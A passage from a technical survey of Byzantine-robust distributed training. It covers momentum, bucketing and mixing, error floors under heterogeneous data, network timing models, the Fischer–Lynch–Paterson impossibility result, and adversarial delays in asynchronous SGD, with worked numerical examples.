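The server applies a robust rule to the vectors m<sub>i</sub>. With β = 0.9, independent noise in the gradients largely cancels. As long as the model moves slowly, the noise variance settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) = 1/19 of the original, which reduces the standard deviation to 23%. A steady push does not cancel, so the shift of 1.43 original standard deviations that could corrupt a median in the earlier example is now more than six of the reduced standard deviations from the honest average. The adversary can shrink its push to fit the narrower range, but then it does less than a quarter of the damage.

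With identically distributed data, this removes the floor. After T rounds, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}$$

which goes to zero as T grows. With 25 workers of which 5 are Byzantine, 1/n is 0.04 and δ is 0.2, so recruiting more workers would barely speed up training unless it also lowered the Byzantine fraction. The proof needs the same workers to be Byzantine throughout. If the adversary can move to different workers in every round, as Xie and colleagues allow, the floor returns for every method.

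In their main experiment, Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 25 workers and batches of 32 images. Five workers were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 in the test of inner-product manipulation. Without momentum, all the robust rules, including centred clipping, lost significant accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, which uses small, steady shifts. Momentum improved accuracy for nearly every combination of rule and attack. Centred clipping with momentum did best almost everywhere and came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. These results are better than the proof for centred clipping guarantees, since it covers at most 10% Byzantine workers and has a constant of 4,000.

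Momentum also requires every worker to take part regularly and store its running average, which is difficult for phones that connect intermittently. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the momentum on the server and applies it after aggregation. This sped up training in most of the paper's tests, but it cannot replace worker momentum as a defence because the aggregation rule still receives the noisy gradients. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as resilient as the aggregation rule it uses.

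### When honest workers hold different data

Momentum averages away noise, but a worker with unusual data sends unusual gradients in every round, just as a persistent attacker does. How much harm this does depends on how far honest workers disagree. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure disagreement with two numbers, G and B, for which

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

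at every x. Here f<sub>i</sub> is worker i's loss and f(x) is the average honest loss. G limits the disagreement that remains at the best common model, where ∇f is zero. B limits how much the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point.

Earlier theory bounded the deviation between workers' gradients using G alone, but no such bound holds even for fitting a straight line. Suppose one worker's gradient is x and another's is always 0. Their average squared deviation from their mean is x²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once x is large enough. The squared average gradient is also x²/4, so the bound with both G and B holds with equality when G = 0 and B = 1.

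B lowers the share of Byzantine workers that any method can tolerate, called the breakdown point, from 1/2 to

$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

Suppose there are eight workers and two may be Byzantine. Two workers send gradients that pull the parameter towards 0, and two send gradients that pull it equally hard towards 100. The parameter has no effect on the other four workers' loss, so they always send a gradient of 0. The right answer is 100 if the pair pulling towards 0 is Byzantine, and 0 if the pair pulling towards 100 is. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which answer is right. This happens with only a quarter of the workers Byzantine because they make up half of the workers that influence the answer. The six honest gradients are g, g, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is g/3, and their average squared deviation is 2g²/9, which is twice the squared average. So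 B² = 2, and the formula gives a breakdown point of 1/4.

Below the breakdown point, an error floor remains. For any algorithm there are honest losses on which its output x̂ satisfies

$$\|\nabla f(\hat{x})\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{G^2}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

where the f in the fraction is the number of Byzantine workers. With 100 workers and B² = 2, the fraction is about 0.17 for 10 Byzantine workers, 1 for 20 and 6 for 24. The floor depends on the data, and neither more rounds nor larger batches lower it.

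Allouah and colleagues also looked for the breakdown experimentally. They gave each of ten honest workers images of a single digit, added between one and nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients, and trained a simple classifier. All four robust rules they tried failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. This is consistent with a breakdown point well below one half, although a different rule might not have failed at the same share.

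Large models may avoid the floor. If a model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data at once, all honest gradients vanish at the best model and G = 0. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that training then converges to a point where the gradient is zero, despite Byzantine workers, provided B is also small. With a tenth of the workers Byzantine and a rule whose constant is 1, their condition is B² < 1/6. The eight-worker example shows that G = 0 is not enough, since one model can minimise every honest worker's loss and the server still cannot find it.

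### Mixing updates before aggregating them

Rules that look for a typical update work poorly when honest updates differ so much that none is typical. Bucketing is a simple remedy. The server shuffles the updates, groups them into buckets of size s, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. This reduces the variance between honest updates by a factor of s, but one Byzantine update contaminates its whole bucket, so the Byzantine share can rise by the same factor. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, buckets of two produce 13 averages. Up to 5 of these are contaminated, so the Byzantine share can rise from 20% to 38%.

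Karimireddy and colleagues tested buckets of two on handwritten digits split by class among workers. They ran one test with unbalanced data and no attack, and another with the mimic attack described earlier, in which 5 of 25 workers copied the same honest worker.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, with buckets | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
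| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Plain averaging does well on both tests. The three rules that favour typical updates do much worse, but using buckets recovers much of the lost performance.

The random shuffle is a weakness, because an unlucky draw can spread the Byzantine updates over many buckets. Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, avoids randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. At least n − 2f of the updates in each average are honest. A Byzantine update can enter an honest worker's average only by being at least as close to that worker's update as some honest one it displaces, which limits how far it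 can pull. If the rule had robustness coefficient κ before mixing, the new one is

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

When f/n is small, mixing gives Krum and the two medians an error of the best possible order. The experiments used 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. At that size the bound is about 2.5(κ + 1), which is larger than κ itself, so the evidence for mixing comes from the experiments rather than the bound.

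Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier on very uneven data under five attacks. The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Without Byzantine workers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
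| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case result, while bucketing made the geometric median's worst case worse. The trimmed mean gained more than 50 points although its κ was already of the best order, so κ alone does not predict performance. Even the best combination was 19 points below training without attackers. All these runs used worker momentum, so momentum alone would not have been enough.

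### How close the methods are to the best possible

Work from 2025 and 2026 has settled much of the theory for rounds. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, give the floor on the squared gradient for any (f, κ)-robust rule, up to constant factors:

$$\text{without momentum: } \frac{\kappa(\sigma^2 + G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2} \qquad\qquad \text{with worker momentum: } \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

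Momentum removes the error due to noise but leaves the error due to differences in workers' data. Xu and colleagues had warned that these differences can drive workers' momentum vectors apart and even break robust aggregation. Ruan and colleagues limit that concern by showing that worker momentum still removes the noise term as long as κB² is small enough. They also prove that the remaining error floors are unavoidable. Their proof uses a rule built to err as much as the definition of robustness allows, so a particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, may do better.

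Their experiments with 17 workers fit the formulas. When the workers' data differed greatly and each batch had 64 images, momentum made almost no difference, and a gap to plain averaging remained even without an attack. When the data were similar and each batch had one image, momentum closed most of the gap. With four Byzantine workers, very different data and small batches, momentum helped under every attack but never closed the gap completely.

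In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the number of gradients any method of this kind must compute to come within ε of the floor. For losses with many valleys, one term of this bound grows as δσ²/ε⁴ and does not shrink as workers join. They also built methods that match the bound for such losses up to logarithmic factors. For losses with a single valley, their upper bounds also depend on the condition number, the ratio between the loss's steepest and shallowest curvature.

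Gaucher and colleagues reach similar floors more simply. They treat the robust aggregate as a gradient with a bounded error, which lets them reuse existing theory about inexact gradients. Some of the resulting methods need far fewer rounds but have guarantees against fewer attackers. In the worst case, for a condition number of 100, the tolerated share falls from the order of 1/100 to the order of 1/1,000. The researchers also solve the problem of choosing τ for centred clipping by setting it in each step to the distance from the current guess to the 2f-th farthest update. This version requires f < n/3 and has κ = 2f/(n − 3f), which is 0.29 for 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, compared with the lower limit of 0.125.

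All these rules need a value for f, and a cautious guess has a cost. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that if the server prepares for f̂ Byzantine clients when there are really f, the floor rises to the order of

$$\frac{\hat{f}\,G^2}{n - f - \hat{f}}$$

When 5 of 100 clients are Byzantine, preparing for 5 gives about 0.06G² and preparing for 30 gives 0.46G², about eight times as much. Underestimating the number of Byzantine clients can be worse, as Multi-Krum's collapse in the previous section showed.

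Researchers are now extending the approach to newer optimisers. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) proves convergence for Muon, which treats momentum as a matrix and evens out its step across directions. Shi and colleagues give limits only for synchronous methods and leave asynchronous ones to future work.

### What the guarantee needs from timing

The guarantee for training in rounds relies on three conditions that a synchronous network lets the server enforce.

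1. All honest updates are present. The definition of robustness compares the result with the average of n − f honest vectors, and the rule must receive all of them. If the server in the seven-worker example stopped waiting after four updates, two of the four might be Byzantine, and no rule can cope with half.

2. All honest updates are computed on the same model. Otherwise the model's movement adds to their spread. In the earlier asynchronous example, the gradient is 6 at x = 10 and only 0.08 at x = 4.08. The permitted error is κ times the spread, so an adversary gains room to hide.

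3. Each worker has one vote. At most f of the n vectors are Byzantine only because the server accepts one from each worker per round. If it took the next seven updates to arrive, a single Byzantine worker that answered instantly could supply all seven.

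## Synchronous, partially synchronous and asynchronous networks

Training in rounds requires every honest update to arrive within a known time. Computer scientists distinguish three kinds of network by what a designer may assume about how long messages take to arrive.

### Three assumptions about delay

In a *synchronous network*, every message from one honest participant to another arrives within a time limit Δ that the designer knows. In an *asynchronous network*, every such message eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it can take.

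Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, defined two kinds of *partially synchronous network*, which lie between the synchronous and asynchronous extremes. In the first, a limit on message delay holds for the whole run, but the designer does not know it. In the second, the designer knows the limit Δ, but it holds only after an unknown time, called the *global stabilisation time* (GST).

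| Network | A message sent at time s arrives | What the designer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | by s + Δ | – |
| Partially synchronous, unknown limit | by s + Δ | Δ |
| Partially synchronous, eventual limit | by max(s, GST) + Δ | GST |
| Asynchronous | eventually | any limit, since none exists |

Suppose Δ is 2 seconds and GST is second 100. A message sent at second 30 may take until second 102 to arrive, while one sent at second 150 arrives by second 152. *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (Dufay, Paramonov and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives the formula in the third row. In the 1988 version, the network may also lose messages sent before GST.

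Dwork and colleagues also describe the models as games between a protocol designer and an adversary, which differ in the order of moves. In a synchronous network, the adversary chooses the delay limit Δ and the designer then builds a protocol for it. If the limit is unknown, the designer must supply the protocol before the adversary chooses Δ. If the limit holds only eventually, the adversary chooses Δ, the designer builds the protocol, and the adversary then chooses GST, the time from which the limit holds.

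A synchronous network needs a limit on computing time as well as on message delay, because a server waiting for gradients can measure only the total delay. Worker C in the earlier example needed 70 seconds to compute a gradient, so it would miss a 60-second deadline even on a perfect network. Dwork and colleagues therefore also limit how much faster one processor can run than another.

### The adversary as scheduler

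In an asynchronous network, the adversary controls f participants and decides when each message arrives. It may deliver messages in any order and hold one back while thousands of later ones arrive. In the model of *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026), the adversary can also read the messages.

The adversary may not alter or forge an honest participant's message, or withhold one forever. If it could withhold messages forever, it could cut the honest participants off from one another, and no protocol could do anything useful. However, this restriction is of little help to a protocol designer, because it sets no upper bound on how long a message takes to arrive.

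*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) assumes the network can also lose messages. The sender retransmits each message until a copy gets through, so losing a copy only delays the message.

This model is useful even when nobody controls the network, because a guarantee against the worst possible schedule covers any delay caused by congestion, a restart or a phone that is switched off. An attacker can also delay messages deliberately by swamping a machine's connection with junk traffic, which Castro and Liskov consider generally easier than taking control of the machine.

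### Asynchronous networks and asynchronous SGD

In this field, "asynchronous" can describe a training method, as in asynchronous SGD, or an assumption about delay, as in an asynchronous network. Either can apply without the other.

Much of the theory of asynchronous SGD assumes a well-behaved network. Maranjyan and *Ringmaster ASGD* (2025) both first assume that worker i needs at most a fixed time τ<sub>i</sub> for each gradient, then extend their results to times that change arbitrarily. With fixed times, the shortest possible training time is the time that the m fastest workers would need, minimised over m. The quickest method may therefore leave out slow workers. This does no harm if all workers sample the same data and none is hostile.

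Participants can train in rounds on an asynchronous network, as in the method of El-Mhamdi and colleagues. Each node labels its messages with a round number, waits for enough messages with the current number, and then moves to the next round. It ignores late messages from earlier rounds. The rounds are local, so one node may be in round 12 while another is still in round 9.

Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, chose to use rounds because earlier work had found that asynchronous training can reduce accuracy when updates are stale and clients hold different data. Training methods that are called "asynchronous" and have no server differ in what they assume about delay. Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative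 Missions*, point out that AEDFL needs a limit on the delay of updates, while SWIFT and DRACO do not.

### How many messages a node can wait for

A participant in an asynchronous network must decide when to stop waiting for messages. The following argument limits that choice, both for a server and for a peer that counts its own message among the n.

1. Up to f participants may never send anything. A Byzantine participant can stay silent on purpose, and Li and colleagues list this among the attacks they defend against.
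2. Nobody can tell a silent participant from a slow one. However long the node has already waited, an honest message may still be on its way.
3. A node that insists on more than n − f messages may therefore wait for ever. It can safely wait for n − f, because the honest participants alone will eventually supply that many.
4. The f participants it has not heard from may all be honest and slow. In that case, all f Byzantine participants are among those it has heard from.
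5. In the worst case, the node thus has f Byzantine messages and n − 2f honest ones. The honest ones are a majority only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

With ten participants and f = 3, the node waits for seven messages, of which at least four are honest. If the honest participants all send 1 and the Byzantine ones all send −1, the median is 1.

In an asynchronous network with nine participants and f = 3, a node can wait for only six messages. It may then receive 1 three times and −1 three times, while the adversary delays the other three honest messages. Half of the received messages are then Byzantine, which no aggregation rule can handle, as shown earlier. In a synchronous network, the node would have received all six honest messages, enough to outvote the three Byzantine ones.

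Even above the threshold, waiting for fewer messages makes aggregation less accurate. As in the previous section, κ measures a rule's squared error as a multiple of the spread among honest updates, and no rule for n updates can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Replacing n with the n − f messages the node has received raises this lower bound to f/(n − 3f).

| n | f | Messages the node waits for | Honest ones among them, at worst | Lowest possible κ if all n arrive | Lowest possible κ for the messages heard |
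|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | no finite value |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 80 | 0.125 | 0.14 |

By this measure, asynchrony adds little error if few participants are Byzantine, but a great deal if almost a third are. The last column compares the result only with the average of the honest messages that arrived. If the missing participants hold different data, their absence adds further error.

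Del Pozzo and colleagues try to reduce that error by favouring the clients that an aggregator has included least often. In their experiments, this gave roughly equal representation to all but the slowest 2f clients, where f is the number that may crash. Their clients never send false updates. However, they define the problem by assuming that any n − 2f clients have the same best model as all n together. This excludes the difficult case in which the slowest clients hold data that no other client has.

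Peers also need n > 3f so that any two nodes that each wait for n − f messages receive one from the same honest participant. The two groups of senders share at least n − 2f members, which is more than f when n > 3f. With ten participants and f = 3, two groups of seven share at least four members, at least one of whom is honest. With nine, two groups of six may share only the three Byzantine participants, who can send each node something different.

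### What a timeout assumes

Designers often set a timeout, after which the server continues without the missing messages, so that it doesn't wait indefinitely. If the server's guarantee requires all the honest updates, using a timeout means assuming that every honest message arrives before the timeout expires.

Suppose a server has ten workers, three of them Byzantine, and in each round takes the median of the messages that arrive within 60 seconds. The honest workers again send 1 and the Byzantine ones −1. If all ten messages arrive in time, the median is 1. If the adversary delays five honest messages by a minute, the server receives 1 twice and −1 three times. The median is then −1, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

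Because five workers are silent and at most three can be Byzantine, the server can infer that its timeout is too short. If it then waits for at least seven messages before continuing, it is applying the waiting argument and no longer relying on the timeout.

Treating silent workers as Byzantine, as Chen and colleagues' method does, is more dangerous if the server also removes them permanently. Castro and Liskov describe how an attacker could delay honest machines in earlier replicated systems, which stored copies of the same data on several machines, until the others classed them as faulty and excluded them. In the example with ten workers, the adversary needs to get only four honest workers removed, which it can do one at a time, to leave the server with three honest and three Byzantine workers. The removed workers stay excluded even if the network recovers.

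A longer timeout makes such mistakes rarer but slows training. If the server doesn't remove workers that fail to respond, a single Byzantine worker can make every round last until the timeout. A thousand rounds then take about 17 hours with a one-minute timeout and about a week with a ten-minute one.

Measuring delays in advance does not reliably bound later delays, since an attacker can wait until the measurements are over before delaying messages. Dwork and colleagues therefore do not assume that experiments can reveal Δ, the upper bound on message delay. They also reject guessing it, because if the guess is too small, the protocol may soon class every participant as faulty, and its guarantees do not cover faulty participants.

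Timing estimates are much less risky if only speed depends on them. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a central synchroniser waits until enough groups of chips have reported, then adds a short grace window so that slightly late groups can still contribute. It can set the window from running averages of recent step times. The faults in this work are random hardware failures, which past measurements help to predict. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average, some chip failed about every 13 seconds. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%.

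A server facing Byzantine workers could also use a grace window, provided it first waits for n − f messages. If its estimate is wrong, the server loses some time or a few honest updates but still has an honest majority.

### What partial synchrony restores, and when

If a limit on delay exists but nobody knows it, participants can make each round longer than the last. In the protocol of Dwork and colleagues, the time for receiving messages grows by one step per round. If a step takes a second and the true limit is 30 seconds, every round from the thirtieth on is long enough. The 29 shorter rounds take about seven minutes in total. Doubling the wait each time would reach 32 seconds in the sixth round, but may make a round almost twice as long as the true limit.

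Lengthening the rounds later does not undo what participants did in the shorter ones. Designers therefore divide a protocol's guarantees into *safety*, which means that nothing wrong ever happens, and *liveness*, which means that something useful eventually happens. Safety has to hold under any network conditions, while liveness may depend on the delay bound Δ.

Dwork and colleagues show that a protocol that is correct for every possible GST is also safe in an asynchronous network. If it could violate safety there, the violation would happen at some point in time. The adversary could then choose a GST after that point, and the protocol would fail in a partially synchronous network too.

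A partially synchronous system may stop during an attack on the network, but it does not give wrong answers. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, Castro and Liskov (2002) guarantee that clients get their replies once the attack ends, provided only that delays do not keep growing faster than time passes. They argue that this condition is likely to hold in any real system whose operators eventually repair network faults. According to *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (Komatovic, Lewis-Pye and colleagues, 2025), the blockchains Sui, Aptos, Cosmos and Celo all use partially synchronous protocols.

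After GST, the network needs to stay synchronous only long enough for the protocol to finish. With signed messages, the protocol of Dwork and colleagues reaches agreement within 4(n + 1) rounds of GST, or 44 rounds for ten participants.

A trainer that updates its model with whatever arrives before a timeout does not have this kind of safety, because bad steps taken before GST change the model. Unlike a wrong payment, a bad step is not necessarily final, since later gradients may correct it. But a run with a fixed number of rounds may end before GST. A trainer that waits for n − f messages keeps its honest majority in every round, and a slow network only delays it.

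With signatures, exact agreement is possible when fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine in a synchronous network, but only when fewer than a third are in a partially synchronous or asynchronous one, as Dufay and colleagues note. The limit is lower under partial synchrony because, although all honest messages arrive within Δ after GST, the participants never learn that GST has passed. They therefore cannot conclude from silence that a participant is Byzantine.

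The proof by Dwork and colleagues shows how an adversary uses this uncertainty. Suppose nine participants, in three groups of three called P, Q and R, have to agree on 0 or 1.

- In case A, everyone starts with 0 and R has crashed. P and Q must eventually decide 0 without R.
- In case B, everyone starts with 1 and P has crashed. Q and R must eventually decide 1 without P.
- In case C, P starts with 0, R starts with 1 and Q is Byzantine. Q treats P as in case A and R as in case B, while the network delays all messages between P and R until both have decided.

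In case C, P receives the same messages as in case A, so it decides 0, while R decides 1. Signatures do not prevent this, because Q can sign both sets of messages with its own keys.

### The impossibility theorem of 1985

Without a limit on message delay, exact agreement can be impossible to guarantee even when no process sends false messages. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) consider the consensus problem, in which processes each start with 0 or 1 and must agree on one of the two values. The network delivers every message exactly once and unaltered, but the delay can be arbitrarily long, and at most one process may crash. They prove that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions.

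The proof follows the state of the whole system, including the messages in transit. A state is *open* if the run can still end in either 0 or 1, depending on the order in which messages arrive, and *settled* if only one outcome is possible. The adversary tries to keep the state open for ever.

First, at least one starting state is open. Suppose every starting state is settled, and that three processes always decide 0 from inputs 000 and 1 from inputs 111. If the inputs change one at a time, from 000 to 001 to 011 to 111, then at some step changing a single process's input must change the outcome. But if that process crashes before sending anything, the others cannot know its input and must decide the same value in both cases. The starting states before and after that step therefore cannot both be settled.

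Second, from any open state, the adversary can deliver any waiting message without settling the outcome, though it may need to deliver other messages first. Suppose instead that delivering some message m, waiting for process p, always settled the outcome, whatever came before it. There would then be two states, one step apart, such that delivering m settles the outcome at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. Let m′ be the step from the first state to the second.

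- If m′ involves a different process, the order of m and m′ makes no difference to the resulting state. That state would then be settled at both 0 and 1, which is impossible.
- If m′ also involves p, suppose that p pauses before either step. The others cannot tell whether it has crashed, so they must eventually decide without it. When p resumes, it can take step m alone or m′ followed by m. The outcome would have to be 0 in one case and 1 in the other, although the others have already decided.

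Third, the adversary repeats this for each process in turn, always choosing its oldest waiting message. Every message arrives, but the state stays open for ever. No process crashes in this run, but the possibility of a crash is enough to keep the state open, because it prevents the others from waiting for any particular process.

Under the theorem, each protocol has some schedule that prevents it from reaching a decision, but this does not mean that protocols usually fail. The theorem also assumes that a process can crash during the run. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always reaches a decision if all crashes happen before the start and a majority of processes survive.

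### Why the theorem does not rule out learning

The theorem matters when several servers or peers each compute a model, though they can avoid its conclusion by giving up one of its premises. It does not apply to a single trusted server, because that server alone decides which updates to use and no other machine has to agree with its choice.

Honest nodes can give up exact agreement and aim for *approximate agreement*, which only requires them to end up within a chosen distance of one another. Researchers introduced it to get around the theorem. If the nodes' numbers span a range of 8 and each round halves that range, it is below 0.01 after ten rounds. No fixed schedule of messages can keep their numbers apart, since every completed round brings them closer. For vectors, Melnyk's protocol shrinks the radius of the smallest ball around the honest vectors to at most about 71% of its previous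 value in each round, so the radius at least halves every two rounds.

SGD works when nodes' models are nearly equal. If the loss is smooth, its gradients at two nearby models are almost the same, and the difference can be much smaller than the sampling noise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that learning without a server therefore does not require consensus, and they replace it with a goal weaker than approximate agreement. Del Pozzo and colleagues also avoid consensus, which the aggregators would need in order to agree on one set of clients. Instead, a public function assigns each client to an aggregator in every round, and the aggregators' models may differ slightly.

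Participants can also use a randomised protocol instead of a deterministic one, tossing coins whose results the adversary cannot predict. An endless run is still possible, but has probability zero. If each attempt at a decision succeeds with a probability of at least one half, regardless of what happened before, the chance of no decision after 20 attempts is less than one in a million. The protocol of Dufay and colleagues reaches exact agreement this way when fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine, in an expected number of rounds that does not grow with n.

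The waiting argument also applies to nodes that toss coins or accept approximate agreement. Such a node cannot tell a silent participant from a slow one, so it must proceed even when as many as f honest updates are missing, and the adversary chooses which ones.

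## What an adversary can do by delaying honest messages alone

Suppose that no participant is Byzantine and every message arrives unaltered, but an adversary chooses when each one arrives. The aggregation rules described earlier offer no protection, because they guard only against false vectors. How much harm the adversary can do depends on whether the workers hold the same data and on how the server treats late messages.

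### One gradient held back for 50 steps

The simplest example comes from Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018), in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*. Two workers minimise the loss x²/2, whose gradient is x and whose minimum is at 0. Leaving out sampling noise, each ordinary update with step size α multiplies x by 1 − α. Both workers compute a gradient at the starting point x₀. The adversary holds back the second worker's gradient while the first worker makes τ updates, and then delivers it. The result is

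$$x = \left((1-\alpha)^{\tau} - \alpha\right) x_0$$

With x₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and τ = 50, the first worker brings x down to 0.052. The held gradient is still 10, so applying it subtracts 1 and leaves x at −0.95, 18 times as far from the minimum as before. The first worker needs 28 more updates to get that close again.

If the adversary repeats this, each round of 51 updates leaves 9.5% of the previous distance to the minimum. Without delays, that reduction would take about 22 updates, so training is 2.3 times slower. If the adversary holds each gradient for 500 updates instead, the jump is no larger but undoes far more progress, and training is about 23 times slower. At a fixed step size, the slowdown grows in proportion to τ once τ is large enough. In their theorem, Alistarh and colleagues describe training as τ times slower, a larger slowdown than their calculation supports. At this step size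 the factor is about τ/22.

A smaller step size protects against the attack, at a price:

| Step size | x after 50 updates | x after the held gradient arrives | Delay needed to push x further from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.052 | −0.95 | 29 updates |
| 0.03 | 2.18 | 1.88 | 138 updates |
| 0.01 | 6.05 | 5.95 | 528 updates |

With a step size of 0.01, a gradient that arrives 50 updates late still points the right way and does no harm. But even without delays, training now takes 524 updates to get as far as it did in 50 with the earlier, larger step size.

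Alistarh and colleagues also give a variant of SGD that withstands such delays. It divides training into epochs, halves the step size after each one, and discards any gradient that a worker computed in an earlier epoch. For losses with a single valley, and with a step size chosen to suit τ, the slowdown is at most of the order of √(τn). With two workers and a delay of 5,000 updates, this means a slowdown of the order of 100 instead of 5,000. The proof relies on each worker starting a new gradient only after finishing the last one. In any stretch of Kn updates, fewer than n gradients can have waited for more than Kn updates, so the adversary can make only a few gradients very stale.

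The two results are compatible because the choices come in a different order. In the first, the designer fixes the step size and the adversary then picks a delay long enough to do damage. In the second, the designer picks the step size to suit a known maximum delay, but an asynchronous network has no known maximum.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the longest delay

In 2022, two groups proved convergence guarantees that do not depend on the longest delay. *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one worker that needs a microsecond per gradient and another that needs a second. Earlier theory predicted a correspondingly large slowdown because the slow worker's gradients arrive a million updates late, even though 99.9999% of the updates use a fresh gradient.

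The proof compares the real model with an imaginary one that receives each gradient at the moment a worker starts computing it. The two models differ only by the gradients still in transit, of which there are at most n − 1. In the example with two workers, one gradient was missing, so the gap was 0.1 × 10 = 1 whether the adversary held it for 50 updates or 500. If every gradient has length at most g, the gap is at most (n − 1)ηg, where η is the step size. A designer can make this bound as small as necessary without knowing the delays.

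Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning*, reached similar results by a different counting argument. If n workers are always busy, the average staleness is about n, regardless of the longest delay. The table gives the number of updates needed to bring the average squared gradient down to ε, up to constant factors. σ² is again the variance of the gradient noise, and all workers sample the same data.

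| Step size | Updates needed | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (earlier theory) | σ²/ε² + τ/ε | No delay exceeds τ |
| Fixed | σ²/ε² + √(nτ)/ε | No delay exceeds τ |
| Fixed | σ²/ε² + ng/ε<sup>3/2</sup> + n/ε | No gradient is longer than g |
| Reduced for late gradients | σ²/ε² + n/ε | Delays are independent of the data |

When one worker needs a microsecond and the other a second, the delay term falls from 1,000,000/ε in the first row to about 1,400/ε in the second and 2/ε in the last. In long runs the term σ²/ε² dominates, so delays have almost no effect.

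Only the last two rows apply to an asynchronous network, and each has a condition that may fail. Koloskova and colleagues consider a limit on gradient length unrealistic in many cases. Clipping, which shortens long gradients, would enforce such a limit. They expect clipping to make training equally robust to slow workers, but do not prove this.

The last row avoids that condition by giving a gradient with staleness τ a step size of at most 1/(4Lτ), where L limits how quickly the gradient changes as the model changes. In the example L is 1, so the gradient that arrives 50 updates late gets a step size of 0.005 instead of 0.1, and moves x from 0.052 to 0.002 instead of to −0.95. Koloskova and colleagues show that the server may also drop the gradient by setting its step size to zero. At most half of all gradients can be more than twice as stale as the average, so dropping those wastes at most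 half the work.

### When the delay depends on the data

Shrinking or dropping late gradients is safe only if their lateness is unrelated to their content. Mishchenko and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and point out that it can fail when inputs vary in length. Dahan, Reshef and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD*, argue that such cases are common in modern training. Long text sequences and video clips take longer to process, so their gradients are systematically staler.

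Suppose half of the data points are 0 and half are 10, every worker samples from all of them, and the loss on data point a is ½(x − a)², as before. The best x is 5. Suppose also that gradients computed on a 10 always arrive late.

| Treatment of late gradients | Where x settles |
|---|---|
| The server drops them | 0 |
| The server gives them a fifth of the usual step size | 1.67 |
| The server applies them with the same small step size as the rest | Around 5 |

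An adversary that can read messages, as in Melnyk's model, can create this dependence deliberately by delaying only the gradients that pull towards 10. The attack works through the rule meant to protect training from stale gradients.

The guarantee for a fixed step size and limited gradients still holds, because it does not use the independence assumption. Mishchenko and colleagues prove that, for losses with a single valley, the excess loss after T updates is at most 3gD√(n/T), where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. But this bound shows no speedup from adding workers. A hundred equally fast workers make a hundred times as many updates as one in the same time, but they also need a hundred times as many to reach the same bound.

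Dahan and colleagues removed that drawback for smooth losses with a single valley. They start from momentum kept on the server, where each past gradient's weight shrinks by a factor β with every update. Ordinary momentum treats a late gradient as if it were new. Their *ordered momentum* gives it the weight it would have by now if it had arrived on time:

$$m \leftarrow \beta\, m + (1-\beta)\,\beta^{\tau} g_{\text{late}}$$

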